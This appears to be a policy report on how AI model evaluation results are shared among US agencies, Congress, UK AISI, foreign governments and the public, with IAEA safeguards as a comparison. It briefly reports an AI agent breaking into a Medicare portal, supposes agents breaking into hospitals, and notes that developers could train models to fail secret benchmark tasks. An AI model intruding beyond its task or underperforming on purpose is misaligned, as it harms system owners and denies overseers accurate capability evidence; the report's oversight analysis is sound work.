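The arguments for letting the NSA do the testing are speed and expertise. Its staff know how skilled attackers work, which makes them better at judging what matters for defence. They have the clearances to use classified test questions, and they can compare a model's methods with those of foreign intelligence services. They can also act without waiting for someone to write a tear line, a version of the findings that leaves out sensitive sources and methods. This could save several days when a model is a week from release.

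Semafor's *View* columnist thinks the real use of the guidelines is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. On this view, secondary use is one of the aims of early access. That aim is legitimate for a government, but a developer should know about it before handing over a model for a safety test.

The obvious weakness is that the NSA may benefit from the abilities it is supposed to warn about. Its tests may also be narrow, since the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and its staff would have to divide their time. Rosen and O'Brien's report notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time developers gave them, and recommends giving agencies the full 30 days for testing alongside any defensive use of the model.

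Sharing information for named purposes helps defenders more than a warning alone would. CISA can't write good instructions for hospitals if it doesn't know how the model got in. A civilian body can send CISA the method, leave out the developer's training secrets, and make CISA agree not to use any of the information for espionage or regulation.

But it is hard to check whether a secret agency has kept its promise. If the NSA broke into a foreign ministry through the same kind of flaw, CAISI would probably not hear of it, and the NSA could plausibly claim to have found the flaw independently. An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, could compare the dates on the NSA's files with CAISI's record of what it sent. This would catch careless misuse, but probably not well-hidden misuse.

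Limits on the purposes for which agencies may use information can also make officials too cautious. In August 2001 the FBI kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the 11 September hijackers, because staff believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases required it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules. Any limit on the use of AI findings therefore needs a clear exception for emergencies, with someone on call to interpret it.

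Defined warnings should earn the most trust from developers, who can read the list of warnings before agreeing to testing and know what CAISI will share. An agency also can't misuse a method it never received. CAISI can send the warnings quickly because it doesn't have to negotiate each one. In the hospital example, it would report the flaw itself directly to the program's maker.

However, a list of warnings, like a search of a developer's logs, can cover only the dangers that people thought of in advance. Defenders who receive short warnings may also ask for the details that the system was designed to withhold.

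There is little direct evidence on how much developers' trust depends on these rules. Five companies signed agreements with CAISI even though the NSA takes part in TRAINS, and companies later accepted a framework that gives the NSA the leading role. This suggests that a security agency's involvement doesn't by itself deter developers, but the companies may have agreed under pressure, and their consent doesn't show how much information they will share.

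Defined warnings are probably the best default for a body that depends on voluntary access. A security agency that needs more could request it in writing for a named defensive purpose, and CAISI could record what it sent and why. Tests that need classified questions would still require cleared specialists. If an agency also wants a model for its own operations, it should ask the developer openly and use a separate contract.

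### How independent CAISI is

The two civilian designs work only if CAISI can refuse a request from a more powerful part of the government. Two unnamed former officials said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think closer ties could bring CAISI more attention and money.

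The report contains no evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal reporting line is a problem even if everyone behaves well, because it can bypass the rules that apply to a formal one. If a White House official phones to ask how a model performed, there may be no record of which secrets CAISI shared or why. CAISI is also in a weak position to object. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

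The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created to lead his AI policy, raises a similar concern. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments show a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. This is Toh's inference from the appointments. Intelligence officials may also be sensible choices when hacking is among the most pressing dangers.

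The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of what developers have to fear. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company's lawsuit against the label was still unresolved in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The label followed an argument over how the military could use Claude, so it doesn't show that officials misuse test data. But under the order, Anthropic would be giving its newest model to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

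Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies it is in conflict with. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the NSA and CAISI both continued working with Anthropic after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company from military workflows.

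The danger would remain even if all the testing moved to a civilian department. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. It isn't public whether CAISI's tests played any part in that decision. A statute could require CAISI to record every transfer of developers' information, including transfers to Commerce, and could protect CAISI's director from dismissal for refusing an improper request.

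### When enforcers should see test data

Sharing test data with criminal investigators and consumer regulators can also make developers less open, though these agencies want the data for a different reason from intelligence agencies. Section 4 of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including with AI agents. A developer whose agent has broken into someone's server may wonder whether it could face such a case. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove if the company didn't know what its agent was doing. Intent would be easier to prove if the company had seen the agent do this before and left it running.

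The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public. If a developer advertised that its model refuses to help hackers, and CAISI found that it usually helps them, the FTC would have good reason to look at the claim. But the FTC could easily misread the data. If CAISI had tested a version without model safeguards, the result would not show whether the advertisement was true, because the advertisement describes the product on sale.

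Routine test results should stay with the oversight body. Testers try to make a model fail, and if each failure could lead to a lawsuit, a developer would submit a version less likely to fail, or none at all. Legal protections for companies that report their own mistakes also lose much of their value if another agency can request the same file.

CAISI should alert enforcers when somebody has been seriously hurt or soon could be, or when it has good evidence that a developer lied to the public or to the testers about a serious danger. A company that gives evaluators a doctored model has broken the bargain that justified keeping its results confidential. In either case, CAISI could send the FTC a short notice, and the FTC could use its own legal powers to demand the documents from the company. The company could challenge the demand in court, and CAISI's full file would stay out of the case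 unless a judge ordered its release.

This would let some misconduct go unpunished. CAISI might know that a developer had been careless without having evidence of a lie, and customers would continue using the model. That is acceptable only because CAISI would probably learn much less if it shared everything. The argument is weaker in the EU, where the AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law, because a developer there can't lawfully withhold information that the Commission has demanded, even to avoid a fine.

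## What the public, legislatures and other governments are told

Unlike enforcement agencies, hospital IT managers and most foreign officials can't go to court to obtain a developer's documents, so what they know about a model depends largely on what the developer and the oversight body choose to tell them.

### Five ways to report one result

Suppose that in the hospital test the unreleased model broke in on 12 of 40 attempts. It always used the flaw in the remote-access program, and it did best when testers described the job as a repair. CAISI could report these results in five forms.

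| Form | What it contains | What the reader learns | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | The prompts, the tools, every step of the 40 attempts and the name of the flawed program | Whether the test was sound, because an expert could repeat it | How to repeat the attack |
| Redacted report | The same, without the prompts, the steps or the program's name | How CAISI designed and scored the test | That remote-access software is a good way in |
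| Summary finding | "The model can break into a simulated hospital without human help" | That hospitals should prepare before the release | That this model is worth stealing |
| Aggregate statistics | "Three of the five frontier models tested this year broke in at least once" | How common the danger is, but not whose model poses it | Very little |
| Confidential briefing | A spoken account to a few officials or legislators | As much as they think to ask about | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |

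A summary finding is the easiest for a hospital to act on, but it leaves out how certain CAISI can be about the result. Twelve successes in 40 attempts is a 30% success rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The summary also leaves out whether the testers used a version without model safeguards, which ordinary customers would never get. CAISI could add the number of attempts and the version tested without giving an attacker much help.

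Redaction is harder to get right, because attackers can combine a redacted report with other public information. If a maker of remote-access software releases an urgent fix in the week the report appears, attackers can easily guess the redacted name. They can then compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, and use it against hospitals still running the old version. CAISI would do better to publish the summary at once and hold the redacted report until most hospitals have installed the fix.

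Aggregate statistics protect developers as well as methods. Legislators can see from them that a danger is growing, but customers choosing between the five models can't tell which ones broke in, and the developer of the most dangerous model faces no public pressure to improve it.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's predecessor used to publish results on American models by name. In November 2024 it published a joint report with UK AISI on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

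CAISI became less open in May 2026. The Commerce Department took the announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website within a week of making it, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

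The same article reports that the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Implementing the order is the only reason on record. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but didn't explain the halt. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. CAISI went on testing models and sharing results inside the government.

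The halt was not complete. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 8 July and released both a summary and the full 21-page assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed on 23 July. In 41 exercises on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

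Defenders could use this report because it appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. It contained much less information about American models. Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed and that their 76.2% on the browser exercises is an average. Readers can't tell whether the models are about equally good at hacking or one is far ahead.

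CAISI owes Moonshot no confidentiality, but its agreements with American developers may limit what it can publish about them. That could explain why the July reports were about Chinese models, although the 2024 report shows that a developer can consent to publication. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

UK AISI has continued to publish its findings, including an estimate that open models trail the leading models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its findings also appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI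 agency we need*.

This comparison makes UK AISI look a little better than it should, because developers write the system cards and decide which of the institute's findings to print. They have good reason to prefer findings about problems they have fixed. CAISI may also have found problems that it or the developer did not disclose.

### What Congress asked, and what it received

Democrats in Congress sent three letters in August 2026. On August 3, five senators asked the administration how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. This format is sensible because officials can't withhold the whole answer over one secret detail.

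On the 10th, dozens of members of Congress bypassed the administration and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither was open enough, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

In his letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports, removing documents about the testing agreements and ousting two directors. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and, as appropriate, publish its findings, but its latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly did not cover it. Khanna asked for answers by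 1 September.

Lutnick could ignore the letter because members of the minority party can't compel an answer. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees NIST, complained that in nearly two years his department had produced no documents in response to her requests and had formally replied to none of them (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers all her requests to the department, so it doesn't show what happened to Khanna's letter.

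Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party caucus in the House also plans to ask its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence what caused AI incidents. This could be quick, but a caucus has no subpoena power, so it will learn only what those contacts choose to share.

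The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether the benchmark should be secret

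Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark to decide which models the government should see early. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

Developers that knew the test tasks in advance could also train their models to fail them. A model could then avoid the "covered" label while keeping its other hacking skills.

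These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in August 2026 that tests models on data hidden from them, starting with image analysis. A tester can hide its questions in this way and still publish the test's subjects, scoring method and pass mark. A developer that knew the pass mark could try to aim just below it, but this would be hard without seeing the questions.

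When a whole benchmark is secret, outsiders can't find its mistakes. Suppose the NSA treats a model as covered if it completes at least 45 of 50 tasks, but a software fault makes six of the tasks impossible. No model could score above 44, so none would be covered, and officials might wrongly conclude that the models lack the capabilities being tested. Academics who could see just the scoring rules and the results for each task might notice that every model failed the same six.

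Outsiders can't detect favouritism either. Hickok notes that smaller companies, researchers and journalists have no way to know where the threshold is or how consistently the NSA applies it. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria. The comparison holds for the threshold and the number of models that crossed it. It is weaker for test records, because the record of a hacking test may well help someone hack, a risk that film of a crash test doesn't carry.

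Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline in June, and that the evaluation seems to have had little influence on the decision. Officials may have had better information from other sources, but without even a summary of CAISI's findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence supported the decision.

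The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. As a middle course, it proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

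Such an assessor would probably have found the six broken tasks. It would do less about favouritism, because these centres depend on government money, much of it from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A centre that accused the NSA of sparing a friendly company would be criticising part of its main customer. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessor send its report to the intelligence committees and the Pentagon at the same time.

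### Oversight without publication

When the public can't see a test, people with access to classified information can check it on the public's behalf. Members of Congress can read such information without a security clearance, although their staff need one. In practice, agencies share most of it with only a few committees, mainly the two intelligence committees. Unlike someone reading a report, members can question the people who ran a test, but they can't ask an outside expert about an answer that puzzles them.

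Congressional oversight of AI testing is also split. CAISI answers to the science and commerce committees, while the NSA answers to those on intelligence and the armed forces. If the NSA covered a model that CAISI considered harmless, it's possible that no committee would see both files. Similarly, in Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees GCHQ, while UK AISI's department answers to an ordinary committee that doesn't routinely see classified material.

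Inspectors general can read their departments' files, and they report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Commerce Department's inspector general could compare CAISI's original findings with the versions it sent to the White House to help establish whether anyone had toned them down. But presidents can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

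The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is harder for a president to control. Hickok criticises the order for giving the office no role. It can still use its general audit powers, though intelligence agencies have long resisted it.

Hickok notes that the order also doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. A law could require one within, say, 60 days of each covered model's public release. The summary could give three figures that wouldn't help an attacker: the number of models tested, the number covered, and how often officials had asked a developer to delay or restrict a release.

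A deadline for an unclassified summary needs a penalty or a fallback. In December 2019 Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to produce an unclassified report on who was responsible for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The director's office sent a classified document instead and did not release a public version until February 2021, under a new president. As a fallback, Congress could have the inspector general write the summary if an agency misses its deadline.

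### What whistleblowers may disclose

All these overseers may need an insider to tell them where to look. Suppose a CAISI evaluator learns that officials have rewritten the hospital finding to please the developer. American law protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The evaluator can report this to the inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles federal whistleblowers' complaints.

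The evaluator can also go to a journalist, as long as the information isn't classified and no statute specifically forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights. It held that the agency's own secrecy regulations didn't remove his protection, because only a statute or a presidential order could. The Trade Secrets Act may be such a statute, so an evaluator who told a reporter that officials had changed the finding would be safer than one who handed over the developer's report to prove it.

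NSA staff have a narrower route. They can take an "urgent concern" about classified matters to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the complaint goes through the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the Director of National Intelligence must forward it instead. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads Trump's AI policy and might be the subject of the complaint. In 2019 an acting director held back a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president until Congress learned of it by other means.

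Whistleblower protection for developers' staff varies by place. California's SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who noticed something like the Medicare break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and might not know whether the incident was illegal.

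In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool. Workers may go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. In Britain, employees lose their protection if the disclosure is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence.

SB 53 does not list anyone in a foreign government as a recipient of protected whistleblower reports. An Anthropic employee who thought the company was misleading UK AISI could tell American officials, but would risk their job by telling UK AISI itself.

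### The request to keep models from British testers

By late September 2026, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no explanation, according to Business Standard.

On 24 September, the day after Australia disclosed the Medicare break-in, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to CNA, officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the government said publicly only that UK AISI continued to work closely with Washington and the companies. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations that week proposing a leading role for the institute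 in AI regulation.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so companies could again give models to UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives had not responded to questions about it.

The request may not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company already had reason to be careful, because the American government had taken two of its earlier models offline in June over access by foreign nationals. OpenAI's decision to share Astra shows there was no general ban at that point. Nobody published the request or the reversal, so it is also unclear whether the White House dropped the idea of a prior review or now finishes its reviews faster.

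### When the originator is under pressure

Originator control works well when the supplier is protecting its own secrets. But an American developer that gives UK AISI access to a model may also be protecting its relationship with a government that can restrict its exports, cancel its contracts or delay its next release. The White House can then influence what a British institute sees without giving a legal order or negotiating with Britain.

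The same pressure could affect results that UK AISI already has. Suppose it finds that an unreleased American model can break into water companies' computer systems, and it wants to warn Ireland. If its agreement requires the developer's consent, the developer may consult the US government before answering, and that government would then in effect decide whether Britain can share the warning.

The American government has a legitimate interest here, because if someone stole a powerful hacking model through a weakness in a British laboratory, American hospitals would be among the victims. A short security review before a model goes abroad is reasonable if its length and criteria are known. If the request is informal and has no published end date, UK AISI can't plan its work or tell whether the request reflects caution about security or bargaining over something else.

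Testing agreements could let the developer keep control of the model, its training methods and the transcripts, while leaving UK AISI free to send allies a short warning about a danger to the public. UK AISI would first give the developer a day or two to object to particular details. The agreement could also require the developer to say when a government has asked it to refuse. These terms wouldn't help if the developer never sends the model. A British law compelling access might not help either, since a company could respond by keeping the model out of Britain.

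### What the national institutes share

Most governments have less access than Britain and learn about unreleased models second-hand, if at all. One place they can learn about them is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include government bodies from Japan, Singapore, Canada, Kenya and the EU.

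Thurnherr suggests that the American and British institutes sort information for the network by whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a more capable model.

| Answer | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share by default | Standards for tests, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Unclear | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, results once a model is on sale |
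| Yes to either | Keep from the network, but perhaps tell a trusted ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, detailed reports of attacks on developers |

The sharing described in the first row has practical value. If every country defines an incident differently, nobody can count incidents across borders. Companies also save time when institutes test in similar ways, and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. But Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything may all repeat the same mistake, so some should keep testing in their own way.

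Most of what the network is known to have exchanged comes from that first row. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists the practices members agree on for automated tests and the questions they haven't settled. For their first joint exercise, in 2024, members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, so no company had to share confidential information with the group. Members may pass more sensitive results to each other in private. CAISI and UK AISI clearly do, since their Kimi K3 report used private tests as well as public ones.

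### The US–China incident channel

China isn't a member of the network. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Little is public about what counts as an incident or how quickly either side must report one. No incident report is publicly known to have passed through the channel.

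The most obvious reason to tell another government about an incident would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the NSA. A message could reassure them by giving the time, the systems affected, a way to recognise the agent's traffic and the name of someone who can stop it. It wouldn't need to reveal how the agent got in or anything about the model's training.

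The US government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took months to find the Medicare break-in. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The requirement may shorten such delays if companies look for these incidents.

China would also have to believe the message. A government caught spying could blame a runaway agent, and the other side could not easily check this without the developer's logs. Neither the company nor its government would want to hand those over. A channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused. Regular low-stakes messages, such as notices about software flaws that affect both countries, would give officials some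 practice before an emergency and a record of whether the other side's messages were true.

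## How nuclear inspectors handle states' secrets and intelligence tips

A government that hears another government's account of an incident needs someone it trusts to check the facts. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done this for decades. It holds industrial secrets from most states, and it accepts tips from some states' intelligence services about what other states are hiding.

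### The bargain and the evidence

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to use nuclear energy and trade in the technology. In return for that trade and their neighbours' trust, they accept nuclear safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for these agreements, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and aims to detect the diversion of a "significant" quantity in time to respond. That quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium, the agency's estimate of the amount needed for one bomb.

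The IAEA uses three kinds of information. Most comes from states, which declare their facilities and account for their nuclear material. These accounts contain about 700,000 entries a year, according to the agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Inspectors produce the next largest share. They weigh containers, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect stray uranium particles.

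The remaining information comes from open sources and third parties. Open sources include scientific journals, trade data and pictures from about 20 commercial satellite companies. Third-party information is anything that a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. It may be a report that a company refused to sell someone centrifuge parts, or intelligence from spies.

The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes third-party information as a very small part of the total. That is true by volume, but the 700,000 entries cover only what states chose to declare, and a single tip may concern a building that isn't in any of them.

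The IAEA started asking for intelligence after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), written by two Russian diplomats in a personal capacity, recounts the dispute that followed. In December 1991 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, proposed a unit of two specialists who would receive intelligence from governments and advise him on whether to use it. Western states agreed, but many developing countries objected that the agency would legitimise espionage and interfere in their internal affairs.

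In February 1992 the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency, compromised. The Board confirmed that inspectors could seek extra information and visit extra places, and that they should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It did not endorse Blix's call for members to hand over intelligence. By May 1993 the agency was collecting it anyway, and few governments now dispute its right to do so. Members never negotiated rules for handling tips, so the agency wrote its own.

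### Who may see a state's secrets

Article VII of the IAEA's founding Statute forbids staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their jobs, or to take instructions from anyone outside the agency. Staff sign a confidentiality undertaking before they see any such information, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

Paragraph 5 of the 1972 template requires the agency itself to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns under the agreement to any state, organisation or person, except to staff whose duties require it and, for specific information about a state, to the Board. Even then, it may share only as much as it needs to do its work. It may publish summary figures on a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to do so and the state agrees.

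The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the Board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Because this exposes more secrets, Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover the handling of confidential information, staff's conditions of employment and the response to suspected breaches. The Board must approve it and review it periodically.

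Under paragraph 8 of the template, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises if the state asks. A company with a new type of centrifuge could show inspectors the drawings in its own office without handing them over. A state can also reject individual inspectors, which lets it keep out suspected spies but also people who know its programme too well. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

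The Board receives the agency's findings and conclusions on every state in an annual report, and authorises a shorter public statement. A country can learn from that statement that its neighbour passed, but it can't see the accounts, measurements or building plans behind the result. The Board gets much more detail when there is a dispute. Reports on Iran have listed suspect sites, quantities of enriched uranium and the questions Iran hadn't answered, and journalists have usually obtained them within hours.

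The agency can't privately tell a government what inspectors found, even if that government supplied the tip, because paragraph 5 makes no exception for this. However, the United States and several other governments likely to supply tips regularly sit on the Board, where they can read the results.

### What happens to a tip

Suppose a government believes that a neighbouring state has hidden centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a warehouse. The government has a photograph taken by an informant.

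**Receipt.** According to Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former IAEA officials quoted by Jenkins in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, the government would usually give the material to an assistant in the director general's office or to the head of the nuclear safeguards department, or brief officials at its embassy. The government will probably have degraded the photograph to protect the informant, which makes it harder to authenticate (Hibbs 2012, *Intel Inside*). It may also attach conditions. Rauf said in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*) that suppliers often insist on anonymity and forbid the agency to share the information with the accused state.

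To validate a tip, specialists check whether it makes technical sense. They might ask whether the objects in the picture are the right size for centrifuges, and whether the warehouse has enough electricity to run them. They also judge how credible the source is. If the tip has nothing to do with nuclear material, they drop it.

For every state with an agreement, the agency has a group of staff who assess all the information it holds on that state. To check a tip about a warehouse, they would look for the building in old satellite pictures and in the state's own declarations. If a foreign company had recently refused to sell the state high-speed motors, that would support the tip. The group's evaluation goes to a director and then to a committee for review.

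**Questions to the state.** The agency always asks the state about a concern before taking other action, and it reports that this resolves most concerns. The warehouse may hold dairy machines, which also spin liquids at high speed. But if the photograph's supplier has forbidden the agency to show it, officials can only ask what happens at that address.

If a state has accepted the Additional Protocol, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request access with 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to test for uranium. Otherwise, they need a "special inspection". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA rarely requests one because governments consider it appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation.

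If the state refuses access or its explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to the agency's Board. The Board may demand urgent action. It may also report the state to the UN Security Council, without proof of a bomb programme, if the agency can't verify that no material has gone to weapons. Before acting, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state therefore has a right to answer the agency's finding, but no clear right to see the tip that led to it.

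### North Korea

After its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation. Inspectors took samples and concluded, without needing an informant, that it had separated plutonium several times and so probably had more than it admitted.

The United States then supplied satellite pictures of two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste from the earlier work. Analysing the waste might have let inspectors estimate how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993 the agency showed the pictures to the Board and asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors never confirmed what was at the sites.

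### Syria

The tip about Syria came too late for inspectors to check it fully. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. The United States waited until April 2008 to brief the agency on its evidence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, and by then Syria had cleared the site and built over it. Syria allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs.

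Inspectors could still check what Syria told them. Baker describes Syria saying that it had imported a material to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Intelligence had identified the building's purpose. Inspectors had found uranium and been given a doubtful explanation, but they never got to examine the reactor.

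Western agencies also named three other suspect sites, which Syria kept closed for years. In 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, the IAEA reported processed uranium particles at one of them. So a tip that inspectors can't confirm may still be right, and finding out can take more than fifteen years.

### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Baker thinks American intelligence had probably already told the IAEA. Inspectors didn't have to rely on either source for long, because they visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw the centrifuges themselves.

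In 2009, Iran wrote to the agency about another enrichment plant, at Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced its existence. Iran reportedly did so because it had learned that they knew about the plant. In this case, intelligence led to a declaration without the agency having to accuse Iran.

Documents have been much harder for inspectors to check than buildings, which they can swab for traces of uranium. From 2005 the agency received papers that appeared to show Iranian research on a nuclear warhead. In 2011 Yukiya Amano, then director general, judged the intelligence credible and published his findings, a decision Hibbs calls a calculated risk.

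In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of documents from an Iranian nuclear archive. Israel gave the material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That September Netanyahu complained at the United Nations that the agency's inspectors had not asked Iran a single question about it. A state can give inspectors a tip in confidence and then publicly press them to act on it.

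In its later reports, the agency asked for access to two sites without mentioning the archive. In June 2020 the Board voted to call on Iran to grant it, with Russia and China voting against and seven members abstaining. According to Baker, samples from three suspect sites, including at least some that states had tipped off the agency about, contained uranium particles produced by human activity. Iran struggled to explain them. The tips gave inspectors places to sample, and their own samples showed that nuclear material had been there, though not that every page in the archive was genuine.

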